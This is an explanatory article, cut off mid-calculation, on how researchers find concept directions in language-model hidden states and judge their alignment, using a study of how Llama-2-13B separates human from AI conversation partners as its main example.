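# What it means when different concepts share a direction in a language model

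## Concepts as directions in a model's hidden states

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, and researchers look for patterns in them to learn what information about the input they contain. A concept, such as whether a statement is true or a review is positive, often corresponds to a direction in the space where those numbers serve as coordinates. Researchers now routinely look for such directions, and the directions for two concepts sometimes turn out to be nearly parallel. In one model, for instance, the direction that separates human from AI conversation partners runs close to directions for mental capacities and social roles. Nearly parallel directions may mean that the model represents the concepts as related, or even as the same, but they can also have several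 less interesting causes. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how researchers find the directions.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Before a model processes a text, a program cuts it into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called the token's embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and Google's Gemma-3-12B has 48. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token's numbers separately. Each block computes a new list of the same length and adds it, number by number, to the list it received.

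A hidden state is the running total of these additions for one token at one layer. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define it as the token's input embedding plus the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to and including that layer. A sentence of 20 tokens in a 32-layer model therefore has 640 hidden states. Each one is a list of 3,072 numbers in Llama 3.2 3B and 8,192 in Llama 3.1 70B, the two main models in Kozlowski and Boutyline's *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026). A list of 3,072 numbers is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, where lengths, angles and averages work as they do in three dimensions.

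The researcher has to choose which token's hidden state to read, and at which layer. Many use the last token of the text, because the attention blocks can draw on the whole text at that point. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) studies names that span several tokens and uses the last token of the name. Kozlowski and Boutyline average over all the tokens of a prompt, and report consistent results when they use the last token instead. Most of this work uses a layer in the first half or the middle of the model.

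### Why a concept might be a direction

In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues noticed that in word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". The difference acts as a gender direction, so adding "man" minus "woman" to "queen" gives a result near "king".

The linear representation hypothesis carries this idea over to whole models. In the informal version that Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) give in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, high-level concepts correspond to directions in some representation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the hypothesis as a sum, with one vector for each concept present in the input:

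h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

If a hidden state is a sum of concept vectors, we can find the vector for one concept by subtracting the hidden states of two sentences that differ only in that concept, because all the other terms cancel.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has known counterexamples. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions. The weak version is so loose that hardly any result could refute it. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity is testable only if it specifies a model, a place in the model, a feature and a dataset.

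Researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello, then trained linear classifiers to read the board from its hidden states. Classifiers that labeled stones as black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while those that labeled them as "my stone" or "your stone" reached 99%. The model did represent the board linearly, but by whose stones they were rather than by color. Researchers choose the name for a direction, so the name may not match the distinction the model uses.

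### Three ways to find a direction

All the common methods start with a contrast set, two groups of texts, one with the concept and one without it. The researcher runs the model on every text and records a hidden state at the chosen token and layer.

The simplest recipe is difference in means. Average the hidden states of the first group to get μ₁, average those of the second to get μ₀, and subtract:

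v = μ₁ − μ₀

Differences that vary haphazardly within the groups tend to average out, but any systematic difference between the groups remains, whether or not the researcher intended it. Kozlowski and Boutyline build each of their directions by averaging the differences between ten pairs of antonyms, such as good and bad or great and terrible. Activation Addition, one of the methods that *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises, uses the smallest contrast set, a single pair of prompts. With one pair there is nothing to average, so every incidental difference between the two prompts ends up in the vector.

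A second method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that computes a score w · h + b from a hidden state h. The inner product w · h multiplies matching entries of w and h and adds the results. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until one group scores high and the other low. Because w has as many entries as h, it too can serve as a concept direction, and *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes this use.

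However, the probe's weights need not point the same way as the difference in means. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) explains that a classifier's weights also cancel noise, a point that goes back to work on brain imaging. Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state holds the concept plus some noise, and the second holds only the same noise. The difference in means is (1, 0), since only the first coordinate's average differs between the groups. The best probe is (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate removes the noise from the first. These two directions for the same concept are 45 degrees apart.

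The third method is principal component analysis. The researcher arranges the texts in matched pairs and subtracts one hidden state from the other within each pair, which gives difference vectors d₁, d₂, and so on. The first principal component is the unit-length vector v that maximizes the sum of the squared inner products (dᵢ · v)², so it lies along the line on which the difference vectors extend furthest overall. Because the inner products are squared, v and −v fit equally well. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework, chooses the sign by checking which group of texts scores higher on average along v and flipping v if the wrong group does.

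Some versions first subtract the average difference from every dᵢ, as *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes. If every pair has the same order, with the concept first, this removes the vector that difference in means would have returned and leaves only the way the pairs differ from one another.

### Reading, comparing and changing hidden states

Researchers do four things with a direction v. Here ‖v‖ is the length of v, and v̂ is v divided by its length, which keeps only the direction.

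Projection measures how far a hidden state lies along the direction:

p = h · v̂

Cosine similarity compares two directions u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine of two directions is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Two directions count as aligned when their cosine is further from zero than a suitable baseline. "Aligned" is a geometric term here and is unrelated to AI alignment. Cosines are also useful for checking a single direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares each pair's difference vector with the average of all the difference vectors, to see how well the average describes the individual pairs.

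Steering adds the direction to hidden states while the model runs, and the researcher watches what happens to the output:

h′ = h + α v̂

The number α sets the strength. Kozlowski and Boutyline chose 0.33 times the length of the hidden state, after trials in which that value changed the answers without making them incoherent.

Ablation takes away the component along the direction and leaves the rest:

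h′ = h − (h · v̂) v̂

Afterwards the projection is exactly zero. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes a version in which the researcher removes the component at every token and every layer, so that no later layer can reintroduce it.

Projection and probing can show that information about a concept is present in the hidden states. Steering and ablation test whether the model uses that information, and they can give a different result. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained probes that, in the larger Qwen models, distinguished almost perfectly between prompts asking for an explanation suited to a specialist and prompts asking for one suited to a small child. Steering along the probes' directions had almost no effect on the models' answers.

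How a direction is computed also matters. Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions, from a noise-cancelling probe to the difference in means, for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The best probes ranked a random example with the concept above a random example without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the difference in means. But the difference in means was better for steering. On truthfulness, the best probe shifted the models' answers only 21–64% as much as the difference in means did when both disturbed unrelated text equally.

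The cosine between two concepts can therefore depend on how their directions are computed. Li and colleagues studied six concepts, including whether an answer will be graded and whether mistakes are costly. When they used differences in means, a single principal component accounted for 68–97% of the variance among the six, depending on the model. When they used probe weights from the same kind of hidden states, the six directions were nearly perpendicular, with every cosine between −0.25 and 0.25. Depending on the method, the six concepts look like either one concept or six separate ones. Li and colleagues attribute the large shared component to a signal that somebody has modified the prompt. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their design, because both halves of every pair contain an added framing sentence. The high percentage could also arise if one of the six difference vectors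 were much longer than the others.

A cosine also depends on how we choose to measure lengths and angles in the space. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that differences in means and probe weights are different kinds of mathematical object, although a computer stores both as lists of d numbers. If we rewrite the hidden states in units that make the first coordinate ten times as large, the first entry of a difference in means grows tenfold, while the first entry of a probe has to shrink tenfold to give the same scores. Cosines change under this rewriting even though the model stays the same.

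### A worked example

Take a model with hidden states of only three numbers and feed it four short texts. The numbers are invented.

| Text | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| A sentence about a dog | (3, 1, 2) |
| A sentence about a stone | (1, 0, 0) |
| A chat with a human partner | (2, 3, 1) |
| A chat with an AI partner | (0, 1, 0) |

Each group has one text, so its mean is that text's hidden state. The animacy direction, for living versus lifeless things, is dog minus stone, or (2, 1, 2). The human-versus-AI direction is human partner minus AI partner, or (2, 2, 1). Both have length 3, since the squares of their entries sum to 9. Their inner product is 2×2 + 1×2 + 2×1 = 8, so the cosine is 8 / (3 × 3), or about 0.89, and the angle between them is roughly 27 degrees.

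Projecting all four hidden states onto the animacy direction gives 3.67 for the dog, 0.67 for the stone, 3.00 for the human partner and 0.33 for the AI partner. A researcher who had found the animacy direction from dogs and stones alone would see that the human partner's projection is close to the dog's and the AI partner's is close to the stone's. Steering shows the same overlap, since adding a vector of length 1 along the human-versus-AI direction raises the animacy projection by 0.89.

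Even at a cosine of 0.89, ablating the animacy direction doesn't completely remove the difference between the human and AI partners. The gap between them shrinks from a length of 3 to about 1.37, and the model could still use what remains to tell them apart.

### Five explanations for one cosine

Suppose the directions for animacy and for human versus AI are nearly parallel in a real model. At least five things could explain this.

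- The measurement: hidden states in this model vary so much along a few coordinates that almost any two difference vectors come out nearly parallel, these two included.
- The example sentences: the texts about living things and the texts about human partners both happen to contain more words like "she" and "he", and both directions have picked up the pronouns.
- Co-occurrence in training data: words for people and words for living things turn up in similar contexts, as do words for AI and words for lifeless objects, and the model learned similar representations from those patterns.
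- A shared axis: animacy and human versus AI are separate concepts in the model, but each has a position on some broader dimension, perhaps how much a thing resembles a person.
- Shared meaning: the model uses one representation both to tell a dog from a stone and to tell a human partner from an AI.

Several of these explanations can hold at once. A shared axis may well come from co-occurrence in the training text, and a careless set of example sentences can then raise the cosine further. In the worked example, the directions (2, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 1) have a common part, (2, 1, 1), and each adds one unit along a different axis. The common part could be a pronoun, a broad dimension of personhood, or a mix of the two, and the cosine would be 0.89 in every case.

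## A study of how one model distinguishes human from AI partners

The direction that separates human from AI conversation partners comes from *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI*, a study by Rachel Metzgar, then a doctoral student in psychology at Princeton. Metzgar tested whether a model's hidden states differ depending on whether its instructions name a human or an AI as its partner, and whether that difference is related to mental capacities such as emotion and attention.

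The study is unfinished and has not been peer reviewed. It is public only as slides from a March 2026 talk, and in July 2026 Metzgar's CV still listed the paper on these experiments as in preparation. The conversation experiments use only one model, Llama-2-13B-Chat, which Meta released in 2023. It is much weaker than current models, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

### Conversations that differ only in a label

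Metzgar simulated conversations between two copies of the model, a participant and a partner. The participant's instructions described its partner as either "a human" named Gregory or Rebecca, or "an AI" named ChatGPT or GPT-4. The partner was always a copy of the same model, whatever the label. Fifty simulated participants each discussed 40 topics, for a total of 2,000 five-turn conversations.

In another 2,000 conversations, which served as a control, the participant's instructions contained the words "a human" or "an AI" only as a code word for the session. An effect should appear in both sets of conversations if the words alone influence the model, but only in the first set if the model has to take them as a description of its partner.

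Metzgar compared the transcripts on 23 measures. The partner label changed 17 of them, while the code word, which served as the control, changed none. When the label was "a human", the model asked more questions, used more fillers and more phrases about mental states, and said "like" more often. When it was "an AI", the model was more polite and positive. Some of the 17 measures are totals of others, but the contrast with the control is still clear.

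The design copies an experiment with people. Metzgar had 23 volunteers each hold 40 spoken conversations in a brain scanner, with partners that were labeled human or AI but were all AI systems. In *Thinking Machines or Thinking Minds?*, Metzgar analyzed the first 15 volunteers and found that they rated the conversations with "humans" as better. Some later described the "chatbots" as repetitive or scripted. The label changed the volunteers' speech much less than it changed the model's writing, and some of the changes were different. For example, the volunteers used more mental-state phrases with partners labeled AI, whereas the model used more with partners labeled human.

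*Comparing LLM and Human Responses to Human- and AI-labeled Partners* (Metzgar and Graziano, 2026), a companion study, used 2,000 simulated conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. Like Llama, GPT-3.5 asked more questions and used more mental-state language when its partner was labeled "a human", and was more positive when the label was "an AI". But it was more polite to partners labeled human, while Llama was more polite to those labeled AI. The companion study covers only behavior because OpenAI does not publish GPT-3.5's weights, so outside researchers cannot read its hidden states.

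### Reading the label from hidden states

For the probes, Metzgar followed *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, in which Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on the same Llama model to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Metzgar recorded the hidden state, a list of 5,120 numbers, at the token where the participant is about to respond. She did this at 41 layers, counting the embeddings as one and the model's ordinary layers as the other 40.

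At every layer, she trained a separate linear probe on 80% of the conversations to predict whether the label was "a human" or "an AI", then tested it on the other 20%. She then did the same for the code words. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| | Partner label | Code word |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the best layer | 79.5% | 55.0% |
| Average accuracy over all layers | 73.6% | 51.7% |
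| Layers above chance | 41 of 41 | 0 of 41 |

The 55.0% for the code word is the best of 41 attempts and does not differ reliably from chance after correcting for the number of tests. So the words "a human" and "an AI" somewhere in the instructions are not enough for a probe to succeed.

However, the code-word instructions used as a control have no counterpart to the partners' names, such as "Gregory" and "ChatGPT", in the partner instructions. With only four names, a random split puts all of them in both the training and the test conversations, so a probe could score well by picking up traces of particular names. Names can have a large effect on a model, and *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) investigates how models infer a user's demographics from cues such as names and occupations. Testing the probes on names absent from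 their training data would show whether they had learned anything more general.

### Steering with the probes

To test whether the model uses the information the probes read, Metzgar steered it with the probes' weights while it answered 60 questions. At each of the 15 layers where the probes were most accurate, she added the weights to the final token's hidden state to steer toward "human" and subtracted them to steer toward "AI".

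One question was how to ask a neighbor to be quieter without being rude. The model gave a numbered list of tips without steering, and a similar list when steered toward "AI". When steered toward "human", it wrote in a chatty voice, with "you know" and "right?" and stage directions such as smiling, giggling and blushing.

Across all the questions, the two directions of steering produced different results on 13 of 21 language measures. The partner label had changed 15 of these measures in the conversations. Steering changed 11 of those 15, all in the same direction as the label had. The four it did not change included politeness and positive sentiment.

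The count of 13 is probably somewhat high. Metzgar tried six strengths and chose one partly because it changed many measures while keeping the text reasonably varied. Choosing a setting for its large effect makes the effect look larger than it would in a fresh test. Another slide lists nine changed measures at the same strength. Metzgar also doesn't report results from steering along random directions of the same length, which would show how much any disturbance of that size changes the model's style.

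### Comparing the partner direction with concept directions

The next experiment tests what the partner direction represents. Metzgar wrote contrast sets for ten mental dimensions: subjective experience, emotions, agency, intentions, prediction, cognition, social cognition, attention, embodiment and social roles. Each has 40 prompts about a human and 40 matched prompts about an AI. Three further dimensions (formality, expertise and helpfulness) concern how people and assistants communicate. One control is about biological processes and the other is about round and angular shapes.

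The table gives shortened versions of some prompts.

| Dimension | Human side | AI side |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | A human takes a deep breath to calm down | An AI runs a cooldown routine to reduce processing intensity |
| Agency | A human takes a risk instead of staying with the familiar | An AI selects a high-variance strategy |
| Attention | A human searches a cluttered desk for one item | An AI retrieves the database entries that match a query |
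| Social roles | A human is a worker, friend and caretaker in one day | An AI switches modes depending on which system calls it |
| Formality | Someone sends three short messages in a row | Someone composes one comprehensive message |
| Expertise | Someone knows the basics but is confused by exceptions | A system handles exceptions with ease |
| Helpfulness | A request and its fulfillment, with no mutual exchange | A genuine dialogue |
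| Biological control | A human's cells divide to repair a wound | An AI's subroutines replicate to repair a module |
| Shapes control | A smooth, round pebble | A jagged crystal |

The bottom row contrasts round with angular shapes. Neither side corresponds to humans or AI, so any alignment between this contrast and the partner direction would point to a fault in the method.

For each dimension, Metzgar computed a contrast vector between the two groups of prompts and took its cosine with the weights of the partner probe. She labels the result R², which suggests that she squared the cosines. Squaring removes the sign, so a contrast vector pointing away from "human" would count as just as aligned as one pointing toward it. She repeated the calculation on many random resamples of the prompts to see how much the results depended on particular ones.

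Across layers 6 to 40, all ten mental dimensions aligned with the partner direction more than either control did. Each of the 20 comparisons had a p-value below 0.001, which means a difference this large would be very unlikely by chance alone, but a p-value does not measure the size of the difference. Metzgar singles out attention, social cognition and cognitive processing as especially relevant to the partner direction.

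Formality and helpfulness did not differ significantly from the shapes control (p = 0.52 and 0.81), but both differed from the biological control. Expertise differed from the shapes control but not from the biological control (p = 0.59). The wording may explain this difference. The expertise example contrasts "someone" with "a system", which nearly names a human and a machine, while the formality example uses "someone" on both sides. The helpfulness example puts a simple exchange of request and fulfillment on the human side, though that sounds more like using an assistant. If other helpfulness pairs do the opposite, that alone would weaken the helpfulness vector.

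Metzgar cautiously concludes that the partner direction seems to contain information about mental capacities specifically, rather than about biology or communication style. She has also begun to steer the model with the concept directions, starting with the one for attention, to see whether they change its behavior as the partner direction does. So far, she reports only that they might.

### Human ratings of experience and agency

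People judge minds along two dimensions, experience and agency. In 2007 the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner had more than 2,000 people compare pairs of characters on 18 mental capacities. The 13 characters included a baby, a dog, a robot and God. The two dimensions accounted for nearly all the variation in the ratings. Experience is the capacity to feel things such as hunger, fear, pain and joy. Agency, according to Science News' *Two dimensions of mind perception*, includes self-control, morality, memory, planning and thought.

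Experience and agency can vary separately. God scored 0.20 on experience and 0.80 on agency, while a five-month-old baby scored 0.71 and 0.17. But humans usually score higher than machines on both. An adult woman scored above 0.9 on each, while the robot scored 0.13 and 0.22. In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) asked 529 people about ChatGPT, and they rated it below adults on both thinking and experience, though above infants and animals on thinking. A contrast between humans and AI therefore mixes the two dimensions, and a direction found from it could align with either or both.

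Metzgar gave the same survey to a base model, which is a model that developers have not yet trained to act as a chat assistant. Its answers also produced two dimensions, but they did not match the human ones well. One depended mostly on capacities such as hunger, rage and joy, yet the characters' positions on it barely correlated with human ratings of experience (−0.14) or agency (−0.03). The other depended partly on planning, morality and self-control, and correlated more strongly with human ratings of both experience (0.72) and agency (0.50). With 13 characters, only the correlation with experience was statistically reliable.

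Metzgar also compared the two arrangements of characters as wholes. She rotated and rescaled one to fit the other as closely as possible, then measured the remaining mismatch on a scale from 0 (a perfect fit) to 1 (no fit). The mismatch was 0.70, a weak fit but better than chance (p = 0.03). She also prompted the model to think about each character and checked whether characters with similar human ratings had similar hidden states. She describes the overall correspondence between the model and human folk psychology as partial.

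Human-like answers would not have settled the matter either. *Machine Theory of Mind*, a preprint by other researchers, examines models whose answers about minds resemble people's but have a different structure behind them. Metzgar's follow-up project, *Mind and Moral Status Attribution in Large Language Models*, extends the survey to six models trained to follow instructions. The project also includes ablating a direction for attributing minds, to test whether the models' judgments about moral status depend on that direction.

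### Partner or conversational style

The code-word control shows that the probe needs more than the words "a human" or "an AI" in the instructions. Metzgar interprets the probe as detecting the partner's identity, but it could instead be detecting the style of the conversation.

When the probe reads a hidden state, the conversation already contains replies from the participant, and the label has affected how the participant wrote them. The human-labeled conversations contain more questions, fillers and uses of "like", and attention blocks can carry information about these differences to the token where the probe reads. A probe that detects casual writing would therefore predict the label quite well. It would fail on the code-word conversations, because the code word changed none of the 23 measures and left no difference in style to detect. Both accounts predict the accuracies in the table.

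Probes for a user's traits respond to small changes in style. *What gives you away*, a LessWrong post, describes such probes in a small Llama model. Adding one emoji to a message changed the predicted gender in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female, and changed the predicted mood in half of the pairs. Changes in formality and contractions affected the hidden states early, at around layer 6.

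Metzgar's probes beat chance even at the embeddings, which is hard to explain by partner identity. No attention block has operated at that stage, so a hidden state depends only on its own token. If that token were always the same, such as a fixed marker for the start of a reply, a probe could do no better than chance. The tokens therefore probably differed between the two sets of conversations, perhaps because partners in one set ended their messages with a question mark more often. The probes at the embeddings and the next four layers were not reliably better than the control, so the effect there is small. The higher accuracy in later layers could come from the label, from style elsewhere in the conversation, or from both.

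Steering does not show which of the two accounts is right. Metzgar found that adding the probe's weights produced more fillers, more questions and more "like", but this would also happen if the weights pointed from formal to casual writing. The giggling answer about the neighbor also looks like a departure from the model's usual assistant character, which other researchers have tied to a separate direction, the Assistant Axis. A better test would be to ask the steered model who it is talking to, or to give it a task where the right answer depends on whether its partner is human.

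The formality direction aligned no better than the shapes did, but this doesn't necessarily count against the style account, because the formality prompts describe formal and informal messages without being formal or informal themselves. For example, "Think about someone sending three short messages in a row" is no more casual than its counterpart about a single comprehensive message. A direction for the topic of formality may therefore differ from the direction along which hidden states differ when a conversation is casual.

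Two changes to the experiment would help separate the effect of the label from that of conversational style. The researcher could apply a probe to the hidden state just before the participant's first reply, when the label has not yet affected any text. Or the researcher could use a crossed design, taking finished conversations and swapping the labels in the instructions so that half of the casual conversations have an AI label, and then check whether the probe's predictions follow the label or the style. Metzgar has already partly addressed the problem by comparing the concept vectors with hidden states from a bare instruction, "You are talking to" followed by one of 28 names and a label. Those hidden states can't reflect conversational style because there is no conversation.

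### What the biological prompts control for

Even if the probe does detect the partner's identity, its alignment with the mental dimensions may partly result from how those dimensions were built. Metzgar's emotions dimension contrasts a human having an emotion with an AI doing something loosely similar. Each of the 80 prompts names a human or an AI, so the resulting vector includes a human-versus-AI contrast. It would probably align somewhat with the partner direction even if the model's representations of emotion and of partners were unrelated.

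Something other than naming a human or an AI affects how strongly prompts align with the partner direction. The biological prompts name one or the other every time, as the mental prompts do, but they aligned less strongly.

The naming probably still accounts for part of the alignment. Formality differed from the biological control but not from the shapes control, which suggests that the biological prompts aligned more than the shapes prompts did. The ten mental dimensions are also not ten independent findings, since all of them include the same contrast. Metzgar has begun to measure how closely they align with one another.

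Whatever the mental prompts contribute beyond naming a human or an AI may not be about minds, either. In the examples, the human side of a mental prompt uses everyday language (a deep breath, a cluttered desk) and the AI side uses technical language (a cooldown routine, a high-variance strategy). The biological example uses technical language on both sides, with dividing cells on one and replicating subroutines on the other. If the partner direction partly separates casual from technical writing, the mental prompts would align with it more than the biological ones do, whatever the model represents about minds. The biological vector may also have a lower cosine because it contains more content unrelated to partners, such as wounds and cells. A broader property than mind, such as animacy, could also be more prominent in the mental prompts.

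It would help to build the mental directions from prompts that never mention an AI. Metzgar has started an experiment close to this, with 224 short sentences that all have "He" as the subject and cover attention, memory, sensation, belief, desire, emotion and intention. It is meant to test whether sentences that attribute a mental state have more similar hidden states than their shared words and grammar would predict. A direction from sentences like these would not have the human-versus-AI contrast built in, so a high cosine with the partner direction would be much better evidence that the model connects human partners with minds.

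## How to tell whether two directions are aligned

A cosine of 0.3 between the partner direction and a direction for emotions could be strong evidence of a connection, or it could be typical of almost any two concepts in the model. To tell which, a researcher needs to know how large the cosine usually is between unrelated concepts. It also helps to know how large it is between two measurements of the same direction, because noise in the example texts keeps them from matching perfectly.

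### Random directions

If one direction is fixed and another is picked at random, we can choose coordinates so that the fixed direction is the first axis. The cosine between them is then the first entry of the random unit vector. The squares of that vector's d entries add up to 1, and all the entries have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. Each entry is also equally likely to be positive or negative, so the cosine has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. In three dimensions the standard deviation is 0.58, so a cosine of 0.5 could easily arise by chance. In the 5,120 dimensions of Metzgar's Llama model, it is 0.014.

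By this standard, even very small cosines are statistically significant. In 5,120 dimensions, a cosine of 0.05 is more than three standard deviations from zero, though the angle is still 87 degrees. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses the same value as a threshold for models with 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions and puts it at more than three standard deviations. That is correct for 4,096 dimensions, but in 2,560 dimensions a cosine of 0.05 is only 2.5 standard deviations from zero.

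A cosine can also be small but far from what chance would produce. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) compares the main axis along which 500 concept vectors differ in Google's Gemma3-27B with a direction for refusing requests. It describes the two as nearly orthogonal because their cosine is −0.09. The angle between them is about 95 degrees, which is close to a right angle, but the model has 5,376 dimensions, so −0.09 is more than six standard deviations from the average of zero for random directions.

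Metzgar appears to report squared cosines, which for random directions in d dimensions average 1/d rather than zero, or about 0.0002 when d is 5,120. A search for the closest of many directions needs a higher threshold than a single comparison, because the largest of 1,000 random cosines in 5,120 dimensions is typically around 0.045.

Even with these adjustments, random directions are a weak baseline, because researchers compute concept directions from hidden states, which aren't spread evenly through the space.

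### What unrelated hidden states have in common

Most hidden states in a model share a large common component. Suppose every hidden state is the sum of a common vector of length 3 and an individual part of length 1, with the individual parts perpendicular to the common vector and to one another. The inner product of two hidden states is then 9 and each has a squared length of 10, so their cosine is 0.9 even though their individual parts are unrelated. Subtracting the average hidden state from each one, which is called centring, brings the cosine down to 0.

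In real models, even unrelated texts can have cosines close to 1. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports average cosines above 0.90 between unrelated questions in several Qwen-family models. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), 20 emotionally neutral factual sentences gave a baseline of 0.988 in Gemma-3. When baselines are this high, a positive cosine can indicate a difference. The vectors for "happy" and "sad" in SmolLM2, another small model, had a cosine of 0.322, which is 0.486 below that model's baseline. No pair of opposite emotions had a negative cosine in any model in the comparison. Cosines between input embeddings are already mostly positive in almost all the models that *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) covers.

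The common component does not inflate the cosine between two differences in means, because subtracting one average from the other cancels it. A probe can absorb it into the constant b. The common component therefore can't explain the alignment that Metzgar found between contrast vectors and probe weights. It does matter for a direction built without a contrast, such as the average of hidden states from texts about joy.

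The first token of a text causes a related problem. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) averaged hidden states over all the tokens of a word or phrase and found cosines of about 1.000 for essentially any pair of words, including random ones. The hidden state at the first position was so large for every word that it dominated the average. For example, if the first hidden state has length 1,000 and is the same in every text, and four other tokens have hidden states of length 10 in unrelated directions, the cosine between two such averages is 0.9996. Cárdenas Piepereit solved the problem by leaving out the first position.

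Subtracting one group's average from the other's does not always remove this artifact. If the texts on one side of a contrast set have 20 tokens and those on the other side have 25, the first token contributes 1,000/20 = 50 to one average and 1,000/25 = 40 to the other, so the difference in means keeps a component of length 10 along the first token's direction. The directions for two unrelated concepts would both have such a component if each concept's contrast set had longer texts on one side.

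### Dominant dimensions

Hidden states also vary much more along a few dimensions than along the others, and centring doesn't change this. If one coordinate ranges over hundreds while the rest range over single digits, the difference between almost any two groups of texts is largest in that coordinate. That coordinate alone can then make two such differences nearly parallel or nearly opposite.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compared safety directions from a base model and its successor and found that the raw cosines were unstable. For one model, they ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on how the data was split. The researchers did not interpret these values and instead divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model. Using each model's own standard deviations would have put the two directions in slightly different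 coordinate systems, where the angle between them is not well defined.

Dominant dimensions can even reverse a comparison. Cárdenas Piepereit measured how similarly two models, Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, arrange the same inputs. On centered kernel alignment, a common similarity measure, the trained models scored 0.013–0.015 in their middle layers, while untrained copies with random weights scored 0.81–0.82. On a measure based only on which inputs are nearest neighbors, the trained models scored higher, as expected, at 0.18–0.30 compared with 0.05–0.06 for the untrained ones. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the reversal to a few very large dimensions in the trained models.

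We can adjust the chance level for uneven spread. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances of the hidden states along their principal components. The effective number of dimensions is

k = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

The effective dimensionality, k, equals the number of dimensions, d, if all the variances are equal, and is close to 1 if one variance is much larger than all the others together. The cosine between two differences of randomly chosen hidden states has a standard deviation of roughly 1/√k. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports an effective dimensionality below 100 for its data in a model with 8,192 dimensions. If k is 100, such differences typically have cosines of around 0.1 in magnitude, about nine times the value for random directions in 8,192 dimensions.

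### Whitening and the causal inner product

Whitening rescales the space so that hidden states vary equally in every direction. Let μ be the average hidden state and Σ the covariance matrix, which lists how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. The whitened hidden state is

h′ = Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

With a single coordinate, this means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. After whitening, the cosine between two differences in means u and v is

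uᵀΣ⁻¹v / √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u · vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

The causal inner product, which Park and colleagues proposed, uses the same idea with a different covariance. At its last step, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary by taking the inner product of the final hidden state with a vector for that token, the unembedding vector. Let Σ_γ be the covariance of these vectors over the whole vocabulary. The causal inner product of two directions γ and γ′ in that space is

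⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Σ_γ⁻¹ γ′

The causal inner product is meant to make the directions for two concepts perpendicular whenever one concept can change without the other. For example, a word can switch from English to French and stay masculine.

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, used whitening to compare 28 contrasts between pairs of languages, such as English and French, in three models. Most pairs of contrasts with no language in common were nearly perpendicular. They warn that whitening can produce this result by itself in a high-dimensional space, so they looked at the exceptions, which tended to involve related languages.

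Their warning also applies to whitened hidden states. Whitening magnifies the directions in which hidden states vary least, and a difference computed from a limited number of texts may be mostly noise along those directions. Independent noise in two vectors pulls their cosine toward zero. Whitening also requires inverting Σ, which is possible only if there are more hidden states than dimensions. Metzgar's 2,000 conversations give 2,000 hidden states per layer in 5,120 dimensions, so whitening them would require extra assumptions. The causal inner product avoids this problem because it computes Σ from the vocabulary, which has 32,000 tokens in Llama 2.

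### When perpendicular directions give correlated projections

Papers on concept directions use "aligned" for two different measurements. One is the cosine between the directions. The other is the correlation, over some set of texts, between the projections onto them. The projections of a hidden state h onto u and v are h · u and h · v when both have length 1. Their covariance over the texts is uᵀΣv and their variances are uᵀΣu and vᵀΣv, so their correlation is

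uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

This equals the cosine if hidden states vary equally in all directions. Otherwise the two can be far apart. Suppose u and v are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of 0.1 with a third direction m, along which hidden states vary a great deal. Let Σ = I + 900mmᵀ, which means that the variance is 901 along m and 1 in every direction perpendicular to it. Then

uᵀΣv = 0 + 900 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 9

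uᵀΣu = vᵀΣv = 1 + 900 × 0.1² = 10

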